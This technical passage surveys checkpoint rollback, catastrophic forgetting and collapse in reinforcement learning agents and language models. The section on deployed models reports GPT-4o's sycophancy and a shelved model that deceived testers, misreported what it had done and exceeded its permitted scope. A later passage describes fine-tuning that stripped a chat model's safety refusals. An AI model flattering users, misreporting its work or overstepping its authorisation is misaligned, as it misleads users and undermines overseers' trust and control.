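The policy's weights are enough to run the agent, but not to continue its training. An actor-critic agent also needs the critic saved at the same time, because a misleading critic, like the one in Kumar's collapsed bidders, would make the restored policy worse again. Many value-based agents also have a target network, a delayed copy of the critic that supplies the training targets, and it should come from the same checkpoint.

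Engineers can easily overlook the optimiser's running averages. A collapsed agent's gradients can stay close to zero for a long time, which leaves Adam's averages small. If the engineer then restores only the weights, the gradients jump back to their normal size and Adam takes oversized steps. Those steps alone could make the restored policy collapse again.

Saving the averages with the weights avoids this problem. Adam keeps two numbers per weight, so the checkpoint becomes three times as large. Clearing the averages also works, but only if the engineer also resets Adam's step counter, which Adam uses to correct for averages that start at zero. Without that correction, the first step is about three times its normal size.

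A replay buffer takes more space than a small network. One step of Walker2d consists of 42 numbers (two observations of 17 numbers each, six torques, the reward and an end marker), so a million steps take about 170 megabytes. The engineer does not need to save a new copy with every checkpoint, because experience enters the buffer in order. Deleting everything newer than the checkpoint restores the old contents, unless the buffer has begun to overwrite its oldest entries. Some of the newer experience may be worth keeping, because the critic can learn from it which actions lead to a fall.

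The state of the random number generator determines which actions the agent samples and which batches it draws. If the engineer restores this state along with everything else, and the computation is deterministic, the run repeats exactly, including the collapse. This is useful for diagnosis, since the engineer can change one setting at a time and see whether the collapse still happens. A new random seed is better for repairing the run.

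### Detecting a real drop

Returns vary from episode to episode, so a few bad ones do not prove that the policy has got worse. Ctrl-Z, which Dasagi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a statistical test to decide. The agent trains for 30 episodes. The program then freezes the weights, runs 20 evaluation episodes, and saves the weights together with the 20 returns. It compares these returns with those of every earlier checkpoint:

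ρ = pairs in which the current return is higher ÷ all pairs

With 20 episodes on each side, there are 400 pairs. If the lowest ρ is below 0.1, the program reloads the checkpoint that produced it.

Suppose each evaluation has three episodes, and an earlier checkpoint scored 20, 25 and 40. If the current policy scores 10, 12 and 30, the current return is higher in two of the nine possible pairs, because 30 exceeds both 20 and 25. That gives ρ = 2/9, or 0.22, so training continues. If the current policy scores 10, 12 and 18, none of its returns exceeds an earlier one, so ρ is 0 and the agent reverts.

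False alarms are rare. For two equally good policies with 20 episodes each, ρ averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a value below 0.1 would be more than four standard deviations below the average. But with such a low threshold, the test misses moderate drops. If returns follow a normal distribution, the average return has to fall by about 1.8 standard deviations before the expected ρ reaches 0.1. A robot that averages 3,000 with a standard deviation of 500 would have to fall to about 2,100.

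Comparing against every checkpoint helps detect slow declines. If this robot lost 100 points at each evaluation, its ρ against the previous checkpoint would stay near 0.44 and never trigger a reversion, but its ρ against the peak checkpoint would reach the threshold after about nine evaluations.

The test has two weaknesses. First, Dasagi and colleagues define ρ so that a tie counts as a loss, whereas the Mann–Whitney tests on which they based it usually count a tie as half a win. Two policies that both earn the maximum in every episode therefore give ρ = 0 and cause a needless reversion. Second, after a deep collapse, a mediocre checkpoint and an excellent one may both beat the current policy in every pair. Both then have ρ = 0, so the program needs another way to choose between them.

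To set the threshold, Dasagi and colleagues trained REINFORCE to balance a pole, with 50 random seeds for each of several thresholds. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best. They then tested Ctrl-Z on six simulated robot tasks, for a million steps each. They show that on two of these tasks, a DDPG agent with a learning rate of 0.002, twice the recommended value, recovered slowly from drops in performance without Ctrl-Z and quickly with it.

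A broader test of the rollback method, Ctrl-Z, multiplied every training setting by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, using the same factors with and without rollback. Ctrl-Z improved DDPG in five of the six tasks. It made no significant difference to TD3, which is more stable and had less to recover from. The score was the average reward over all of training, so it does not show how much of the gain came from shallower drops in reward and how much from shorter ones.

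Ctrl-Z restores only the network weights and leaves the optimiser's state as it was. Dasagi and colleagues used RMSProp, which keeps a running average of squared gradients. Adam also keeps an average of the gradients themselves, so not restoring its state could cause more trouble.

### Choosing the checkpoint

The checkpoint with the highest recorded return is often worse than that return suggests. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and the measurement error in each average return has a standard deviation of 100 points. The best-looking one will seem about 190 points better than it is. Running the top few checkpoints again on new episodes removes most of this bias.

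*For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the timing of a checkpoint matters. They trained TD3 for 5 million steps and looked at the last million. After any given evaluation, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten would be at least 50% worse. An engineer who keeps the final weights may therefore save the policy during a dip.

TD7 adds several features to TD3, including a saved copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, for use after training. Before each round of updates, the program holds the current policy fixed for up to 20 episodes and records its lowest return. If this is higher than the checkpoint's lowest return, the current policy becomes the new checkpoint. If an episode's return falls below the checkpoint's lowest, the program stops the assessment early and resumes training.

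Selecting by the minimum return favours reliable policies. A policy that scores 3,000 in 19 episodes but only 400 in the 20th, when the robot falls over, averages 2,870. TD7 would instead select a policy that scores 2,700 every time, because its minimum is much higher despite the lower average. In practice, selecting by the average gave similar returns after 5 million steps.

TD7 always continues training from the latest weights, never from the checkpoint. A collapsed agent therefore stays collapsed unless it recovers on its own, but the checkpoint still gives the engineer a working policy. To measure the benefit, Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents the same way and tested either the checkpoint or the latest policy. The table gives the returns after a million steps, averaged over ten runs.

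| Task | Checkpoint | Latest policy |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17,434 | 17,420 |
| Hopper | 3,512 | 2,940 |
| Walker2d | 6,097 | 5,765 |
| Ant | 8,509 | 8,748 |
| Humanoid | 7,429 | 7,162 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap on all five tasks. After 5 million steps, however, they did not overlap on Walker2d, where TD7 scored 7,397 and a version without checkpoints scored 6,519. Long assessments slow early learning because the agent keeps collecting data with an outdated policy. When Fujimoto and colleagues allowed 50 assessment episodes from the start, the return on HalfCheetah after 300,000 steps was 6,658 instead of 15,031. TD7 therefore uses a single episode per assessment for the first 750,000 steps.

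Ctrl-Z and TD7 both choose a checkpoint by its returns, which can stay high while the network is damaged. In Moalla's PPO agents, this damage came before the collapse, so a checkpoint from the peak may play well but have little plasticity left. If so, an agent that resumes from it would soon collapse again. An older checkpoint would have a healthier network but less skill.

Measuring each checkpoint's capacity loss can help the engineer pick the most recent one that still learns well. If every skilled checkpoint has lost too much capacity, the engineer can still train a fresh network to imitate the best one.

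### What to change before resuming

Rollback does not remove the cause of a collapse. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of collapsing in any stretch of 100,000 steps. An agent restored with the same settings has the same chance, and only about 3% of such agents would get through 500,000 steps without another collapse.

Rollback can still be worthwhile if collapses happen by chance. Dasagi and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.002 after each reversion, and DDPG still did better than without rollback. The restored agent samples different actions and batches, so it may avoid the bad update next time. When the damage builds up steadily, as in Moalla's agents, retrying from the same checkpoint is likely to end the same way.

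The right change depends on the fault. If single updates moved the policy too far, a lower learning rate or fewer passes over each batch may help, although fewer passes only delayed the collapse in Moalla's experiments. If the agent had stopped reaching useful states, it needs demonstrations or different starting points. If the reward was wrong, the engineer has to correct it first.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combined copying weights with changing the settings. They trained between 10 and 80 agents in parallel. Every one to ten million steps, the program compared each agent's last ten returns with those of the others. In one version, an agent in the bottom 20% received the weights and settings of a randomly chosen agent from the top 20%. The program then multiplied each setting, such as the learning rate, by 0.8 or 1.2 before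 training continued. Unlike a rollback, which restores an agent's own earlier weights, this gives the failing agent a current policy.

The comparison group was an equal number of agents trained separately with random settings. The score is the best agent's performance as a percentage of human performance, averaged over the tasks.

| Tasks | Separate agents | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|
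| 15 DeepMind Lab levels (3D mazes and similar) | 93% | 106% |
| 4 Atari games | 147% | 181% |
| 6 StarCraft II mini-games | 36% | 39% |

On DeepMind Lab, Jaderberg and colleagues also tried copying only the weights or only the settings. Copying the weights alone helped somewhat, but copying both worked best. This supports changing the settings after a rollback, although the experiment did not examine collapsed agents separately. The method needs many agents, and results were less reliable with ten or fewer. It also cannot protect against a fault that all the agents share. If the reward is faulty, the top-scoring agent may be the one that exploits it most, and the others will copy it.

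### Rebuilding a policy from its saved outputs

If no usable checkpoint exists, records of what the agent did may be enough to rebuild it. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 1.7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps on mathematics problems. At each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 256 problems, and they saved all 4,096. They then returned to the base model and tried to reach the same result using only the saved responses. In a separate run they did the same with logic puzzles.

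Repeating the original reinforcement learning updates on the saved responses did not work. On a mathematics test, accuracy rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. Sheng and colleagues trace the failure to the baseline, which here is the average reward for the problem. For one problem, the average update on the saved responses follows the gradient of

−KL(correct responses ‖ copy) + KL(all responses ‖ copy)

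multiplied by a positive weight. Here KL is the divergence between the original model's distribution of responses and that of the copy. The term for correct responses pulls the copy towards the original's successes. The term for all responses comes from the baseline and pushes the copy away from the original. It has no effect while the two models are identical, but small numerical differences are enough to separate them, and the push then widens the gap. A standard correction for the difference between the models delayed the sharp drop until about step 600. An engineer who reloads an old policy and trains it in this way on responses from the failed run could cause the same kind of drift.

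Imitation was stable when Sheng and colleagues trained the base model to reproduce every saved response, right or wrong, with one update per batch in the original order. This training minimises the same divergence that the baseline increases, so it tends to correct its own errors. Throughout training, the copy's scores on four tests stayed within an average of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original's, although it was trained without rewards.

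The last batches alone were often enough. The table gives the remaining gap to the fully trained model in percentage points, averaged over tests allowing 1 to 32 attempts per problem. The GSM8K row is for a smaller model, SmolLM2, which has 360 million weights.

| Test | Base model | After imitating all batches | After imitating the last batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
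| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 71.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.6 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

Training on its last 50 batches reduced SmolLM2's gap on GSM8K to 0.9 points. Imitation was less exact outside language. In a maze task, the original solved 25.2% of mazes at the first attempt, compared with 23.8% for a copy trained on all the batches and 15.7% for one trained only on the last batch.

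The order of the batches matters when rebuilding a collapsed agent. When Sheng and colleagues presented them in reverse, the copy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as it reached the earliest responses. The copy ends up close to whichever policy wrote the last responses it saw, so an engineer rebuilding a collapsed model should stop at the last batch before the collapse. Sheng and colleagues did not try this because the runs they copied had not collapsed.

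A batch of saved responses is also a small backup. Its 4,096 responses take up at most about 100 megabytes, compared with 3.4 gigabytes for the weights of the model that wrote them, though all 1,000 batches together could take up far more than the weights. The responses can also be used to train a different model: a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights improved about as much on two mathematics tests when trained on them as when trained on new responses from the fully trained model. A model trained on saved responses starts from the base model, so it does not inherit damaged weights, but it does learn bad habits already present in the responses.

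### Rollback of deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and had concluded by 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

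No measured score had collapsed. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A program like Ctrl-Z would not have reverted to an earlier checkpoint, because it reacts only to a falling score.

OpenAI believes that several changes together contributed to the sycophancy, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Restoring the old model removed the behaviour but did not correct the rewards. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter statement on the rollback, therefore announced changes to how the company collects and uses feedback, with more weight on users'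 long-term satisfaction. The rollback also removed the update's intended improvements in areas such as memory and more recent data.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI confirmed shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before its planned October release. In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

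The model had also improved in some ways. Jain said it was less inclined to avoid tasks, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. Keeping the predecessor in service avoids the new faults but gives up these gains. To keep them, OpenAI would have to repair the model or train it again. Repeating the reinforcement learning from the base model would help only if that stage had caused the faults and OpenAI changed the training that produced them.

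## Forgotten tasks and how quickly they are relearned

Rollback discards everything an agent has learned since the checkpoint. If a robot loses the ability to walk on flat ground while learning to climb stairs, rolling back to before that training would restore its walking but erase its climbing. The robot has suffered catastrophic forgetting rather than a loss of plasticity, because it learned the stairs well. Its engineer wants to restore the old skill and keep the new one. How much training this takes depends on how much of the old skill survives in the network.

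### How learning one task damages another

Both tasks use the same weights, so an update for one also changes the network's output on the other. A model with only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, can show this. Suppose its output for walking is 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ and should be 5, while its output for climbing is *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ and should be 1. The loss on each task is half the squared error. Training on walking has brought the weights to 1.8 and 0.9, so the walking output is 4.5 and the walking loss is 0.125.

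The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. At these weights, the gradient is (−1, −0.5) for walking and (2.6, 5.2) for climbing. Their dot product is −1 × 2.6 − 0.5 × 5.2 = −5.2. A negative dot product means the gradients point in opposing directions, so a training step that lowers the loss on climbing raises the loss on walking.

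With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on climbing moves the weights to 1.54 and 0.38. The climbing loss falls from 3.38 to 0.85, and the walking loss rises from 0.125 to 1.19. If training continues until the climbing output is exactly right, the weights end at 1.28 and −0.14, and the walking output is 2.42 instead of 5.

Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks exactly. Training on climbing alone misses that solution because the climbing data contain no information about walking. Training on the two tasks alternately would find it.

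### Whether a lost skill is erased

A poor score on an old task does not show whether the skill is gone or still stored in the weights without reaching the output. One way to find out is to train on the old task again and time it. Psychologists have used this method since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of 1885, and they call the time gained savings:

savings = 1 − relearning time ÷ original learning time

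If the robot took 10,000 episodes to learn to walk and takes 2,500 to relearn, the savings are 75%. Savings are zero if relearning takes as long as learning did the first time, and negative if it takes longer.

In the two-weight model, raising the walking output from 0 to at least 4.5 takes four steps. Relearning it after the climbing training takes three, a savings of 25%. This happens because the output was still at 2.42 when relearning began, so no hidden memory is involved. Savings are better evidence of a hidden skill when performance has fallen all the way to its untrained level.

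*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) timed relearning in two robot policies that imitate demonstrations. Pi0 is a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and its developers had pretrained it on images, text and robot recordings. BC-Transformer is a small policy trained from scratch. Each learned a task, moved on to the next, and then relearned the earlier one from the same data. The table converts the relearning times into savings for four groups of simulated robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

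| Task group | Pi0 | BC-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 93% | −36% |
| LIBERO-10 | 90% | −87% |
| LIBERO-Object | 93% | −80% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 94% | 67% |

The large model, Pi0, relearned its tasks in about a tenth of the original time or less, while the small model usually took longer than it had the first time. But by the time Pi0 relearned a task, it had trained on the next one from the same group, and some of the speed-up could come from that extra practice. To rule this out, researchers would need a control model with the same extra practice but no earlier training on the task.

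Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, invented facts such as the element belonging to a made-up name. One control version was trained on the same names and answers but never together, and another was taught a wrong answer. All versions then trained on about 3,000 new facts without reviewing the old ones. When forgetting was deepest, the model relearned the original facts about 0.7 updates sooner than the first control learned them, a saving of about 18% of the time needed for a completely new fact. Having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage, so practice at answering the question does not explain the faster relearning.

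The model in Zhou's experiment had only partly forgotten the old task and still slightly favoured the right answers before relearning began. Its advantage in relearning remained after a statistical adjustment for this preference. The 18% and the 90% are not comparable, because Zhou's control removes several sources of savings that are still present in the robot figures. Both results also come from supervised learning, where someone supplies good examples of the old task, whereas a collapsed reinforcement learning agent has to find them itself.

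### Forgetting that undoes itself

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where performance collapses but the underlying knowledge survives. One experiment started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a language model that resisted every harmful request in a standard safety test. Training it for ten passes over ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it for ten passes over ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. Ten refusals could hardly have taught the model which requests are harmful, so it must have kept most of that knowledge.

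In a more controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about them, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps. To test how much knowledge remained, they took copies of the model at different times, retrained each for one pass over half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies taken during the collapse scored nearly 100% after this retraining, and those taken at the end of training scored 96%. The retraining did not include the tested answers, so the model must still have known them. The drop in accuracy came mostly from losing the ability to use that knowledge to answer the old questions.

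Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked out how knowledge can become hidden and then return in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a language model on two sets of invented people, drawing the answers for each set from a separate list. Then they trained it only on new people whose answers came from the second list. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on it, and then slowly declined.

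Early in the new training, nearly every update raises the scores of answers on the second list. Because the facts share weights, those scores also rise when the model is asked about old facts. Suppose that for one old fact, the model gives the correct answer, Boston, a score of 5, Denver, also on the first list, a score of 3, and the best answer on the second list a score of 4. If training adds 3 to every score on the second list, that last answer rises to 7 and the model answers wrongly, but Boston still scores higher than Denver. Removing the added 3 would restore the right answer.

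Training itself can remove this shift. Normalisation layers keep the size of the network's internal signal fixed, so a large common shift leaves less room for the part of the signal that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, it needs that part to tell them apart, so the shift shrinks. But small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting decline.

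Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the average change from the model's output scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also trained OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts, and then removed from each weight matrix the direction in which it had changed most. This restored most of the forgotten facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Without the edit, the old facts came back only when the new facts were arbitrary, and stayed hidden when the new facts were about real products, whose names hint at their makers.

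This edit repairs forgetting after it happens and needs no data from the old task, but it does need the weights from before the new training, to calculate what changed. An engineer could restore those weights instead, but the edit keeps more of the new learning. It does lower recall of the new facts somewhat. A policy that learns a task where only a few actions earn reward might also shift towards those actions in every state, but no experiment here tested the edit on a reinforcement learning agent.

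Old knowledge can also return when tasks recur in a cycle. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) describes language models fine-tuned on the same documents in a repeating order. The models began to recover from forgetting a document before they saw it again, an effect called anticipatory recovery. After a model trained on a document, its representation of that document also became less sensitive to updates on other documents, so repetition may make later forgetting milder.

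These findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. A robot that has forgotten how to walk collects poor data when it returns to flat ground, and training on that data might damage what is left of the skill.

### Interference within a single game

An agent can forget one part of a game while it learns another. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested whether this is why agents get stuck. They used Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, with a bonus for exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms full of traps, the agent's score stopped rising at 6,600, even with more training. The researchers then copied the network into a second agent that began every episode where the first had got stuck. The second agent reliably got further and scored up to 14,500.

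A second agent, started where the original got stuck, made progress with either a copy of the original's network or random weights. Because the copied network could learn what lay ahead, a loss of plasticity does not explain why the original was stuck. A lack of exploration does not explain it either, because the original agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond that point. The second agent's one advantage was that it no longer had to keep playing the earlier rooms well.

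Fedus and colleagues repeated the test across the Atari games with ordinary Rainbow agents. The second agent improved the score in 75% of the games, with a median improvement of 25%. Training a single agent for twice as long gave a median improvement of 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network gave 7.4%.

They also trained agents on one stretch of a game at a time, keeping the training targets fixed, and tracked the prediction error in the other stretches. In Pong, training on one stretch usually reduced the error elsewhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, it increased the error in all the others, which matches the opposing gradients of the two-weight model. But the agents had plateaued rather than collapsed, and the second network avoided interference instead of repairing it.

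### Skills lost before they are needed

Engineers often start reinforcement learning from a pretrained policy, hoping the agent will learn the rest of the task faster. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) showed how the agent can lose its pretrained skills before it reaches the part of the task that needs them. They gave a simulated robot arm four jobs in a single episode: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could already do the last two jobs but not the first two.

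The robot arm was pretrained on the later tasks in a sequence, but it had to learn the earlier tasks before it could reach the ones it knew. Within 100,000 steps of training on the earlier tasks, its success rate on one pretrained task, pushing an object around a wall, had fallen to zero. When the arm reached that task again, it improved slowly and learned a different policy from the original. Over the whole sequence, it did hardly better than an arm trained from scratch.

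Wołczyk and colleagues found similar losses in two further experiments. In the first, they pretrained an agent on the later rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and then trained it on the whole game. Its success rate in the first of these rooms fell, and began to rise only after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room again. The rate never returned to its original value. In the second, they used NetHack, a dungeon game, and started from a policy that imitated an expert program well enough to score 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made the policy worse, and it did not recover.

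Pi0 relearned its tasks quickly, so large pretrained models may keep more of a forgotten skill than these smaller networks. Wołczyk and colleagues did not test any model with more than a billion weights. The training also differed, since Pi0 relearned from complete demonstrations, while these agents had to act their own way back to the states where the old skill was useful.

The problem persists when an agent pretrained on recordings starts to learn from its own experience. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, found that many algorithms for this transition either got worse at first or learned very slowly. Their method lets the agent explore more only as its measured performance allows, which greatly reduced the early drop in performance.

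Another common precaution is to let the pretrained agent gather some new experience before its weights change. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how this should make early updates less likely to overwrite old knowledge, but *ANCHOR* (2026) found that it does not reliably prevent early collapse. In the same experiments, the agent could collapse after it stopped training on the previously recorded data. *ANCHOR* proposes penalising the KL divergence from the pretrained policy at the start of online training, then gradually removing the penalty so that the agent can still improve.

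*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) traces a collapse to imitation that continues after the old recordings are gone. The agent then imitates its own recent behaviour, forgets the wide range of behaviour it learned in pretraining, and collects increasingly narrow data. Its feature rank collapses, and then the critic fails. Stopping the imitation partway through training brought substantial recovery, though the benefit did not consistently rise or fall with later stopping times. This is one of the few pieces of evidence from reinforcement learning that removing a cause of forgetting can help after the forgetting has begun.

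### Remedies and what they require

Most remedies must be in place while the agent learns the new task, and each requires the engineer to have kept something from the old task.

| Remedy | What it needs | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Data from the old task | During new training |
| Cloning on old states | Old states and the old policy's action probabilities there | During new training |
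| Kickstarting | The old policy's weights | During new training |
| Elastic weight consolidation | The old weights and an importance score for each | During new training |
| Brief retraining | Data from the old task, or a way to practise it | After the loss |

Replay mixes old data with new, which corresponds to alternating between walking and climbing in the two-weight model. Cloning and kickstarting are both forms of distillation, in which the new policy learns to match the old one's outputs. They add the same penalty to the training loss:

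penalty = average of KL(old policy ‖ current policy)

Cloning averages its loss over stored states from the old task, while kickstarting averages over the states the agent visits now. In NetHack, kickstarting worked best and raised the score from 5,000 to more than 10,000. It failed with the robot arm and in Montezuma's Revenge because the old policy had never learned the early part of the task, and kickstarting made the agent copy that policy's poor behaviour there. Cloning worked well in both because it rehearsed the old skill without interfering with the new one. With cloning, the arm completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts.

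Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) restricts the weights instead of the outputs:

penalty = Σ *F*ᵢ × (old weightᵢ − current weightᵢ)²

where *F*ᵢ measures how strongly the old policy's output depends on weight *i*. In the two-weight model, *F* is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, because the walking output contains 2*w*₁ and *w*₂. Moving the first weight by 0.5 therefore costs 1, and moving the second by 0.5 costs 0.25.

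The penalty treats each weight separately, so it can penalize changes that don't affect the output. Raising *w*₁ by 1 and lowering *w*₂ by 2 leaves the walking output unchanged, but adds a penalty of 8. In Wołczyk's tests, EWC did better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the best alternative in every environment, perhaps partly because of these unnecessary penalties. However, EWC needs no old data during training and little extra computation.

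Replay had a much larger advantage in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, the robot study that measured relearning. On the LIBERO-Object tasks, Pi0's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points after training on later ones without protection, and by 61 points with EWC. When replaying 1,000 stored samples per task, about a fifth of the data, it did not fall. The resistance to forgetting described in the paper's title therefore depends on replay.

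*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) questions such results because standard test tasks often appear in these models' pretraining data. A model may seem to retain a skill when it is drawing on what it memorised in pretraining. In tests with real robots, the success of replay depended heavily on its settings, including how the engineers scaled the recorded actions.

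Penalties for moving away from the old policy have also protected larger agents. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment from Video PreTraining, a 2022 project that pretrained an agent on videos. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning made some progress and then collapsed. However, the penalty can also stop an agent from improving if it holds the agent close to a mediocre policy.

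All of these results concern prevention, as does an experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Keeping the bottom layers of their language model fixed raised its accuracy on old tasks after training on new ones from 11% to 44%. None of the other methods they tried without old data exceeded 22%.

Once an agent has lost a skill, some of the materials saved to prevent forgetting are more useful than others for recovery. Old data can be used to retrain the agent briefly, and mixing in data from the new task should stop it from forgetting that task in turn. An old policy can supply good actions to imitate in old states while the agent continues to practise the new task. EWC is less useful, because anchoring the weights at their current values preserves the damage, and pulling them back towards their old values also undoes the new learning.

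### Why on-policy training forgets less

Retraining can cause forgetting, and how much depends on the method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers. The study trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. It ran each method with many settings and compared models that had become equally good at the new task. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their other abilities, while those trained by SFT lost a substantial part of theirs.

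The difference comes from the data. On-policy training uses the model's own current outputs, so it strengthens good answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model gives the two correct answers to a question probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.6. Keeping only the correct outputs gives a new distribution of 0.75 and 0.25, whose KL divergence from the old one is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92. Training on demonstrations that always use the less likely answer gives a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Both models answer correctly, but the one trained on demonstrations has moved much farther from the original.

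To test whether this distance predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothes, then only on telling even digits from odd. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

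They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training finds the solution with the smallest KL(new ‖ old), but in their measurements the best predictor of forgetting was the opposite direction, KL(old ‖ new). This difference may not matter much in practice, since KL(new ‖ old) still predicted 93% of the variation in forgetting in the small network.

With suitable data, SFT can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose digit labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning. Training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. This result is encouraging for Sheng's method of rebuilding a policy from its saved responses.

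Other researchers had suggested that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it learns to avoid wrong answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the science questions. Models trained on-policy with only correct answers forgot as little as those also trained on wrong ones, while models trained with wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as with SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that on-policy data explained the difference better than a KL penalty or how advantages are calculated. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a possible mechanism in a simple linear classifier, where entirely correct demonstrations can still cause forgetting because the model also learns their style.

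On-policy training does not always protect old skills. Wołczyk's agent in Montezuma's Revenge learned with PPO, an on-policy method, and still lost its skill in rooms it was not visiting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only moderately large models, and they do not know why a larger divergence on the new task damages old abilities.

On-policy training is also a poor way to restore a completely lost skill, for the same reason it is slow to revive a rare action. Demonstrations can help, but they risk making the model forget more of its other skills. *Retaining by Doing* suggests a compromise in which the model generates new training examples at the start of each pass over the data. This substantially reduced forgetting, but using examples generated only once, by the original model, was not enough.

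## Collapse and repair in language models trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the answers it then learns from, so a collapse can cut off its supply of useful data, as it does for a robot that keeps falling over. The model's actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token, and an episode is usually one complete answer. For mathematics problems, a checking program typically compares the final result with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An answer with faulty reasoning but the right result therefore earns the full reward.

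### Groups of answers with nothing to compare

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this kind of training. It works like PPO but has no critic. Instead, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO scores each answer against its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

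If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.001, all eight answers fail 0.999⁸ = 99.2% of the time, and a batch of 256 such problems contains about two groups with nonzero advantages. A single success among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, where subtracting the average alone would give 0.88. GRPO gives a rare success more weight, but the model must still produce one first, like the two-action agent that hardly ever tried the good action.

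A variant called DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers found that this made their model improve faster. It helps much less after a collapse. At a success probability of 0.001, collecting 256 groups with unequal rewards would take about 32,000 problems and 257,000 answers.

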